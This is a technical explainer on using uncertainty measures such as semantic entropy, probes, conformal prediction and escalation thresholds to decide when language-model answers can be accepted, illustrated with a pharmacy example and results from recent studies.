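If the pharmacy accepts only the 600 safest answers, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 2%. Adding the 250 answers with an 8% error rate raises coverage to 85% and selective risk to 32/850, or 3.8%. At full coverage the risk is 9.2%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to errors, the curve would be roughly flat at 9.2%.

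A target for selective risk differs from the cost rule's threshold, c/L, because selective risk is an average over all the accepted answers, while the threshold applies to each answer separately. A pharmacy that aimed for a selective risk of at most 5% could accept 850 answers, because their average error rate is 3.8%. But 250 of those answers would cost less to check than to accept, so the pharmacy would pay 790 instead of 640.

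*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a formula that combines coverage and risk with the cost of errors:

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

Here τ is the lowest probability of being right at which the system should answer, so τ = 1 − c/L, or 0.95 in the example. Accepting the 600 safest answers gives a utility of 0.60 × (0.98 − 0.95) = 0.018, accepting everything gives −0.042, and abstaining on everything gives zero. Multiplying by the 1,000 answers and the error cost of 20 gives a saving of 360 and a loss of 840 compared with checking everything, as in the table.

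Comparisons between systems are fair only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to answer. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

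Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds with TruthRL, a method that trains a model to decide when to abstain. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.6% of the answers withheld by a semantic entropy threshold were wrong, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on token log-probability. For TruthRL, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, because the training had also improved its answers. When they trained the models purely for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a correctness probe, selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL. A developer can change a threshold at any time, while changing how often a model trained to abstain does so usually means training it again.

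### Tuning a threshold to a target error rate

A developer who doesn't know the costs, or whose scores are not calibrated probabilities, can choose a target error rate and look for a threshold that meets it on held-out cases. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this with semantic entropy:

1. Get the model's answer to each held-out question, compute its semantic entropy from ten samples, and mark the answer right or wrong.
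2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers at or below it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there is none, report that the system cannot meet the target.

Suppose 200 held-out answers fall below an uncertainty threshold and 8 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the exact 95% upper bound is 7.1%, so a developer with a 5% target should reject the threshold. Even with no errors, the developer needs 59 accepted answers to support a 5% target with 95% confidence, and 299 to support a 1% target.

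Trying many thresholds creates more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. The strict version of the method therefore fixes K candidate thresholds in advance and divides the allowed chance of failure by K. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score without this correction, so their formal guarantee does not strictly apply to the results.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a related method misses its target. For a 5% target, that method keeps a running total that falls by 0.05 for each right answer accepted and rises by 0.95 for each wrong one. As the threshold rises, the total can cross the permitted limit several times, and the method takes the highest threshold that passes, even if it passes only because of a short run of right answers.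 To fix this, they start from a threshold that separate data has shown to be safe and raise it by only a limited amount.

The table shows Dong and Shinnou's results for three models on trivia questions, averaged over up to 100 random splits of the data into tuning and test cases. For Qwen2.5-3B, no threshold met the 5% target in 34 of the 100 splits, so its averages cover the other 66.

| Model | Error rate answering everything | Answered at 10% target | Error rate | Answered at 5% target | Error rate |
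|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 8.6% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B overall but could answer more questions at the 5% target, which suggests that its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better. The automatic marking accepted any answer similar enough to the reference, so it may have counted some wrong answers as right.

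### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. One simple version works like this:

1. Score labelled cases. Take questions with known answers that the model did not see in training, and give each right answer a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
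2. Take a quantile. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounding up. With 99 cases this is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. Return every answer below it. For a new question, score each possible answer in the same way and return all those that score 0.85 or less, which are the answers with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives dose A 60%, dose B 30% and dose C 10%, the set contains A and B. If it gives them 95%, 3% and 2%, the set contains only A.

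The method relies on the new question resembling the labelled ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise this chance. In general, for a permitted failure rate α,

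P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) explains that the guarantee holds for any choice of score, though a poor score leads to larger sets. At 100% confidence, the set would have to contain every possible answer, which would make it useless.

The guarantee is an average over many cases and does not apply to any single one. Bellotti and Zhao claim too much when they say that a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D has one of the two with 95% probability. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose, with sets that are right 97.5% of the time, and the other 200 are hard, with sets that are right 60% of the time. Overall coverage is (780 + 120)/1,000, or 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the set for a hard case has a 40% chance of being wrong.

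A threshold can also meet its target overall but miss it within subgroups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found this when it applied a standard conformal method to texts about inventions and landmarks together. One remedy is to calculate a separate quantile for each group. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) does this for each class of answer, which guarantees coverage within each class but requires enough labelled cases in every class.

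The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate for a pharmacist who accepts an answer whenever it is the only one in its set. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and 80 of those answers are wrong, while 20 of the larger sets miss the right answer. Coverage is still 90%, but 16% of the answers the pharmacist accepts are wrong. To control that rate, the developer has to tune a threshold for selective risk.

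Free-form replies are a further difficulty because a developer cannot list every possible answer and has to build the set from samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that the coverage target then has to be below the share of questions for which the samples include the right answer. If ten samples include the right answer for only 85% of questions, no set built from them can reach 90% coverage. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), the system abstains when its calibrated set would need an answer it never sampled.

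### What to do above the threshold

The cost rule extends to any action a system might take with an uncertain answer. The action is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by L, exceeds the action's cost.

Abstaining is the simplest action, but it withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. With the 5% target, Llama-3.1-8B would leave about 284 of every 1,000 trivia questions unanswered. About 85 of those answers would be wrong and 199 right, so the user loses more than two right answers for each error avoided. A milder option is to give a less specific answer, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes. A system that is unsure of the exact dose for a patient with kidney disease might say only that the dose should be lower than usual.

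The system can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, or retrieve sources if the model lacks knowledge, and then measure the uncertainty again.

Another option is to send uncertain cases to a stronger model. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. JEV judged which of two AI replies was better. The system accepted its verdict if the highest probability was at least 90%, and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra. (With only two verdicts, this is equivalent to a threshold on entropy.) On 1,610 held-out pairs, the system sent 31.5% to GPT-6 Astra, including 85% of those JEV had misjudged. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.4%. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 92.5% and cost more than twice as much.

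Passing an error to GPT-6 Astra does not guarantee a correction. JEV made about 147 errors on these pairs, including about 125 on pairs it passed to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra got about 84 of the pairs it received wrong, so total errors fell to about 106. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, the system needed to pass on none of the pairs on one benchmark but 90% on a harder one. Li and colleagues therefore advise tuning the threshold on labelled cases from the intended task.

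Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found similar gains from token entropy. On five benchmarks, passing answers with high mean token entropy to a second model raised accuracy by 2.8 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third model or more rarely helped with any of the nine scores tested. Bouchard proves a formula that suggests why. Averaged over all possible shares of cases passed on, the gain in accuracy over passing on the same share at random is

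gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence predicts its own right answers, and AUROC₂ how well that same confidence predicts the second model's. Suppose the models are 70% and 85% accurate and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If the first model's confidence is unrelated to the second model's errors, the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is 0.75, because both models struggle with the same questions, the gain falls to 3.1 points.

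The last option is to pass the case to a person. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, did this for 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, using the length of a model's reasoning as the uncertainty signal. Passing the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to a person cut Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. The same method did not help OpenAI's o3. The Qwen3 result rests on few cases, because the model made only 14 errors without the method. Zellinger and Thomson also assume that the human expert answers every question instantly and perfectly.

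In a Dutch study of breast cancer screening that used real radiologists' decisions, an AI model gave each mammogram a probability of cancer, and the researchers calculated the entropy of that probability for the most suspicious region (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). They used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI decided alone on the 38.1% of examinations where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This combined system performed about as well as having radiologists read everything. It detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9.

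That study used past readings, so it assumed that radiologists would read a case the same way after the AI had passed it to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. The researchers used the known diagnoses, not an uncertainty measure, to decide which AI predictions to hide. They hid all the wrong ones and a few right ones, and told the clinicians that "the model defers to you".

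On these diagnoses, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions, and 55% when the AI deferred to them. After a deferral, they failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI, while unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A hospital that sets its threshold using clinicians' accuracy without AI could therefore overestimate how many errors deferring to them will prevent.

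## Confident errors, changed data and other ways the signal fails

A threshold catches only the errors that come with high uncertainty. In the pharmacy example, 12 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, and their scores give the pharmacist no reason to look at them again. These are confident errors, meaning wrong answers with low measured uncertainty. Some models and kinds of question produce many more of them than others, and their number can rise after the developer has set the threshold.

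### Repeated wrong answers

If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug and gives it in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the dose were correct. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that the usual methods therefore measure whether an answer is stable, and that developers mistake this stability for truth.

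Ten samples can all agree on a wrong answer even when the model is not completely certain of it. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in 35% of cases. At 95%, they will agree in 60% of cases. Taking more samples would expose some of these errors, but not those where the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models were wrong when all their sampled answers to a question had the same meaning. For Qwen3-8B, 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions, and 25% were wrong on English trivia. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

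Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit how far an entropy threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero semantic entropy and 60 of those 400 are wrong. No threshold can separate the 60 from the other 340, because all 400 have the same score. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, and 15% of them are wrong. A developer who wants an error rate of 5% would have to reject every answer or find a second signal.

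### Adding a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a correctness probe as the second signal. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). They graded one low-temperature answer to each question and computed semantic entropy from ten more samples. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's hidden state just before it began to answer. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with the entropy score.

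The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |

The probe helped with Qwen3 because many of the model's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero. The probe gave these answers a wide range of risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. For Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy worked better without the probe.

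With entropy measures alone, Ministral could not get its error rate on BioASQ down to 15% unless it answered very few questions. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold to a strict target, the actual error rate on new questions was well above it. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate the system could reach. Across targets from 5% to 30%, it cut the average gap between target and actual error rate from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points for mean negative log-likelihood, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 points for semantic entropy.

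Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with the probe generally improves on entropy alone, but their detailed results support this much better for measures that need little computation than for full semantic entropy. Adding the probe to mean negative log-likelihood raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, while adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. A developer who already draws ten samples to compute semantic entropy may therefore gain little from a probe, unless the model often repeats its errors, as Qwen3 did.

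Each set had only 150 test questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The tests covered small models and short answers. The probe also needs labelled examples (700 per model and question set here), and it may not work on other kinds of question.

A probe can detect errors that a model's stated confidence does not reveal, and there is some evidence about why. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right. The direction that carries this information is almost perpendicular to the one that controls stated confidence, so changing one barely affects the other. Using the internal estimate to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

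### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, Semantic Energy, that needs no labelled answers. It uses the logits, the token scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 20 and 15 get the same probabilities, 99.3% and 0.7%, as two with logits of 10 and 5. Earlier research found that logits tend to be higher on inputs like those in the training data, so their overall size, which softmax discards, could help to distinguish a fact that appeared often in training from a guess.

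The method samples several replies and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. If all the replies fall into one group, it averages the logits of all the tokens the model wrote and reverses the sign, so a low average logit means high uncertainty.

Over all questions, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 3 to 6 points compared with semantic entropy. On the unanimous questions, it scored between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy scored 0.50 by definition because it gave every answer the same value. The gain is real, but the signal is still weak. Ma and colleagues compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy. The likelihood of an answer's tokens can also differ between unanimous answers, so it might have performed as well.

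Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not a true measure of a model's knowledge, because training does not directly fix their overall level. Semantic Energy also needs raw logits rather than log probabilities, because softmax removes that level. Like correctness probes, it therefore works only on models whose internals the developer can read, which excludes GPT-6 Astra.

### Programs that fail with low entropy

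Confident errors in computer code can have a different cause. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, but whether a program works depends on all of its tokens together. For example, a program that should compare every pair of items in a list may compare only neighbouring items, even though each line looks like ordinary code.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each generated program against tests and compared the results with 17 uncertainty measures, including token entropy, disagreement between samples and another model's judgement. On two sets of short Python tasks, the best measure for each model had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. The best measure varied by model and task set.

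Failing programs often had low entropy, and their entropy overlapped heavily with that of passing programs. Even the least certain 10% of tokens in a program did not reliably indicate an error. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, CodeLlama's tokens had an average probability of 95.6% in failing programs and 94.3% in passing ones. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of these tasks overall, but none of the 10% of programs with the lowest entropy passed, so a developer who accepted those programs would have done worse than one who chose at random.

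On the easier MBPP+ tasks, the same approach sometimes worked. Accepting only the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest token probabilities raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but doing this for OpenCoder made no difference.

Rathnasuriya and Yang tried three common remedies:

- Platt scaling cut CodeLlama's Brier score on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but always forecasting the model's overall pass rate would have scored the same.
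- Generating up to 50 programs per task solved more tasks, but CodeLlama still failed about 90 of the 378. Without tests, a developer also would not know which of the 50 programs to use.
- They told the models to answer "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident. The models generally wrote code anyway. In one case, OpenCoder wrote a program to check for a sum of two squares when the task was about a difference.

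For code, the most direct remedy is to run it. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend using uncertainty to help decide what evidence to collect, such as more tests or a clarification from the developer, but they don't consider low uncertainty sufficient reason to accept a program. Their results come from small models that write one Python program at a time. Current coding agents can run and fix their code before they finish, so their remaining errors may differ.

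### Invented facts, citations and refusals

Stated confidence can fail more badly than entropy. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions. Half had factual answers. The other half were designed to elicit made-up answers, such as questions about people or diseases that do not exist. The right response to these was to decline.

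Stated confidence was highest when the models produced plausible but invented facts. Its AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually came with more confidence than a right one. The mean and variation of token entropy did much better, with an AUROC of 0.757 across all four models.

Mason and Anand then estimated how much each signal would help someone who can check only some of the answers. The table gives the accuracy after checking the answers that were riskiest by each signal. The row for random checks is calculated from the 75.8% starting accuracy and assumes that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

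| Which answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Longest | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Highest token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, plus citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy is a poor guide to whether a citation is real. An invented reference may have low entropy because a model can fluently write "Smith et al., 2024" in a standard format. A real reference often has higher entropy because it requires exact details that the model may only half remember. The pharmacist should therefore confirm in a bibliographic database that a cited study exists, however certain the model appears to be.

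A model trained to say "I don't know" may do so with very low entropy, so entropy alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confident factual answer. A reader can easily tell them apart, but an automatic system might count both as accepted answers. If 200 of the pharmacy's 600 accepted replies were refusals, all 12 errors would be among the other 400, and the error rate for actual answers would be 3% instead of 2%. Developers should remove refusals before they calculate error rates or set thresholds.

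Mason and Anand also offer a formal argument for looking beyond a model's text. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. Mason and Anand prove that a model that sees only the question can't respond correctly in both cases. But that model's token entropy would also be the same in both cases, so the theorem doesn't favor entropy over text. The evidence for entropy comes from the experiment, which suggests that models tend to be less certain of their tokens when they lack the facts.

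### Model size and question type

Stated confidence is generally more useful in larger models than Mason and Anand found. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy across 11 models, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Either small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, or Mason and Anand's questions were unusually misleading.

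Model size has some effect on calibration. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level while their confidence hardly changed. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that mark students' work. The expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.197 for small models and 0.142 for large ones, but size improved accuracy more than calibration.

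Model size has less effect on how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. In the 11-model study, the AUROC of stated confidence was close to 0.5 for models below 2 billion parameters and no higher than 0.66 for the largest. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, yet its AUROC was only 0.51. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), when models evaluated their own answers, the resulting scores ranked those answers about as well in small models as in much larger ones.

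Results from Llama 3.1 8B, which both Mason and Anand and the 11-model study tested, suggest that the type of question explains the reversal. In the 11-model study, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 on science questions and 0.52 on TruthfulQA, slightly better than chance. On Mason and Anand's questions, the AUROC was at most 0.36, which is worse than chance. Model size cannot account for the difference, but the studies also used different prompts and answer formats, which may have contributed.

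Unusual questions can mislead very large models too. Khaitan and colleagues collected overconfident forecasts from such models on open conjectures, although forecasting success is harder than judging a finished answer. But the best models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test gave appropriately low confidence on facts they could not have known, so strong models may avoid the reversal on at least some unanswerable questions.

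Most likely, question type causes the reversal and model size mainly narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. To test this directly, researchers would have to ask large models for their confidence on Mason and Anand's questions. Mason and Anand tested five other models, with up to 671 billion parameters, but measured only token entropy, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.88.

For small models, entropy seems a safer guide than stated confidence when it is available. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Token entropy from a single reply separates their right and wrong answers much better.

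### When the questions or the facts change

A threshold can also fail because the cases change after the developer sets it, which researchers call data drift. The pharmacy might start to get questions about a new group of medicines, or a regulator might change a recommended dose. If the dose changes, the model may keep giving the old, now-incorrect one with the same low entropy as before.

In the invented example with 1,000 answers, accepting 600 and checking 400 cost 640, compared with 1,000 for checking everything. If the error rate among the accepted answers rises from 2% to 6%, accepted errors rise from 12 to 36 and the total cost becomes 400 + 36 × 20 = 1,120, more than checking everything. The system stops being worthwhile when that error rate passes 5%, the same threshold as for a single answer.

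Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael (2023), in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty*, studied whether human corrections can keep an uncertainty measure accurate as the data change. A person marked the point where a falling curve on a graph went from high to low. The machine predicted where the mark would be and gave a probability that its prediction was close enough, then learned from the person's actual mark. The task had five phases of seven graphs each. The first used simple steps, the second used smoother curves, and the last three added different kinds of noise. Bishof and colleagues ran the sequence 30 times, so at each step they could compare the machine's probabilities with how often it was right.

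The original probabilities came from a simple statistical classifier, not from entropy. The new method raised or lowered them after each correction, using the machine's accuracy over roughly the last 24 graphs. It learned by trial and error which adjustments brought the probabilities closer to that accuracy. The gap between stated probability and actual accuracy fell from about 50 to 29 percentage points, averaged over ten definitions of "close enough".

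Much of this gain came from correcting a measure that was badly underconfident from the start, so it does not show how well the method handles drift alone. Just after each change, on the first graph of the second and third phases, accuracy fell sharply and the adjusted probabilities were worse than the original ones. The method could not detect a change until a person had corrected an error, but it recovered over the next few graphs. A pharmacy that relies on corrections would likewise accept some wrong answers before the system adapted.

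*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that continual updates also help methods that produce prediction sets like those of conformal prediction. When the data or the human partner's behaviour changed, a method that kept updating stayed close to its target coverage, while a fixed method drifted away and did not recover.

In a newer test with language models, the 11-model study tuned thresholds on science questions for an error rate of at most 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating for the new questions brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but it then answered only 35% of the questions instead of 99%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over even after recalibration, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

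Changed data sometimes makes the uncertainty measure itself worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models that analyse satellite images made confident errors when the images changed, and a measure of how poorly confidence ranked their answers rose from 0.038 to 0.187 (zero is ideal). The models' confidence did not reveal the change, so a developer who watched only average confidence would have missed it.

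One remedy is to look at the inputs instead. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic and rejects any instruction too unlike the ones used to set its threshold. In four of six tests with changed instructions, this filter rejected 5% to 16% of the inputs that the threshold would have accepted. Between 39% and 72% of these rejected inputs would have produced wrong translations, but the rest were good inputs. In the other two tests, the filter added almost nothing. It also would not help when the facts change, because a question about a medicine's dose looks the same after the recommended dose has changed.

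### A monitoring routine

The pharmacy can find confident errors only by checking some of the answers that the system rates as safe. If staff check only uncertain answers, they will miss the rise from 2% to 6%.

1. Audit a random sample of accepted answers. Staff compare each answer with a drug reference. Asking the same model again is not enough, because it may repeat the error.
2. Set an alarm in advance. With 200 audited answers, the pharmacy could raise an alarm at eight or more errors. If the true error rate is still 2%, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If it has risen to 6%, the alarm goes off about 92% of the time. With 100 answers and an alarm at five errors, false alarms are equally rare, but the chance of catching the rise is only 72%.
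3. Watch the questions too. A sudden change in the topics people ask about, or in the mix of answers the system gives, is a reason to audit early.
4. Check everything after an alarm until the developer has set a new threshold on recent labelled cases.

An audit is fairly cheap. Each check costs 1 but, at an error rate of 2%, prevents an average of 0.4 in harm, so 200 checks have a net cost of 120. Running one such audit for every 10,000 answers would add about 2% to the pharmacy's total cost of 6,400.

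One audit for the whole pharmacy can hide a problem in a small group of questions. Suppose 540 of the 600 accepted answers are about storing medicines, with a 1% error rate, and 60 are about children's doses, with an 11% error rate. The overall rate is still 2%, but the pharmacist should check every answer about a child's dose. A random sample of 200 accepted answers would include only about 20 about children's doses. The pharmacy should therefore draw a separate sample for each important type of question, with larger samples where errors would do more harm.

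Thresholds also need separate tuning for each type of question. Cherif tuned thresholds on one subject and applied them to others. The models hallucinated in 93% of their answers to science questions but only 2.5% of their answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds tuned on subjects with many errors flagged far too many of the common-sense answers. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, was 0.06, about the same as for flagging every answer.

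*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends that developers who have labelled cases from before and after a change set a threshold on each group and use the stricter one. This produced the fewest breaches of the error limit in its tests, but the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and say it needs confirmation. They also advise using more labelled cases than they did, which was 80 to decide on updates and 160 to set new thresholds.

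Uncertainty measures need to be tested again on each new version of a model, even if it is more accurate. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. In the earlier version, failing programs tended to have lower token entropy than passing ones, with an AUROC of 0.44. In the later version, they tended to have higher entropy, with an AUROC of 0.57. A threshold chosen for one version could therefore have the opposite effect on the other.

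## Choosing how to show uncertainty to users

A developer with a tested uncertainty measure must still decide whether and how to show it to the pharmacist. The system could show a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", a hedge in the wording of the answer or highlights on doubtful words. The user studies described here tested these formats with token probabilities, stated confidence or hedges that the researchers wrote, and none displayed an entropy value.

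### Showing the signal or acting on it silently

A system can use an uncertainty measure without showing it to the user. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) proposes a coding assistant that estimates its uncertainty about its code and, if that is high, revises or regenerates the code before the programmer sees it. In one version, the assistant uses the model's hidden states to choose how to generate the code before writing any. A pharmacy system could likewise retrieve a source or consult a stronger model without telling the pharmacist.

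Silent action gives the user nothing extra to read, and it suits problems the system can fix by itself. But the system can't supply a patient's age or open the reference book on the pharmacist's shelf. If it regenerates an answer until the measured uncertainty is low, it may replace one wrong answer with another that has lower uncertainty, and the pharmacist never sees the original warning. It is safer for the system to fix what it can and then show the user any uncertainty that remains.

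### Translating an entropy value

A label such as "Uncertainty: 0.8 bits" would mean little to most pharmacists. With two possible answers, 0.8 bits means the probabilities are about 76% and 24%. With four, it could mean that one answer has a probability of about 86% and the other three share the rest equally. To interpret the score, a pharmacist would need to know how many answers were possible and how often answers with that score turn out to be wrong.

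A developer who has labelled cases can use histogram binning to convert entropy into an error rate. The display could then show "about 15 in 100 answers like this one were wrong".

If there are no labelled cases, the system can show the sampled answers behind the entropy value, for example "six of ten replies gave dose A, three gave dose B and one gave dose C", so the pharmacist knows which alternatives to look up. However, some users might read six out of ten as a 60% chance that dose A is right, and the share of replies that agree may not match the chance that they are correct.

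A third option is to convert the score into a few levels. If p is the estimated probability that the answer is right, the developer chooses two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first measured how well people judge a model's answers without any signal, then tested this rule.

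### What users infer from the answer itself

Steyvers and colleagues ran their experiments with 301 people. In the first, participants read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for short-answer trivia. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

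| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

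In the second experiment, the explanations expressed one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and came in three lengths. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but also with length. It was lowest when the model gave no reasons, higher after short explanations (24 to 34 words) and highest after long ones (typically 64 to 115 words). The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Both figures are low partly because the certainty of the wording did not depend on the model's confidence.

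A long explanation can therefore offset a warning beside it. If the pharmacy system marks an answer as uncertain but then gives three paragraphs supporting it, the pharmacist may be more confident in the answer than if the system had given a single sentence.

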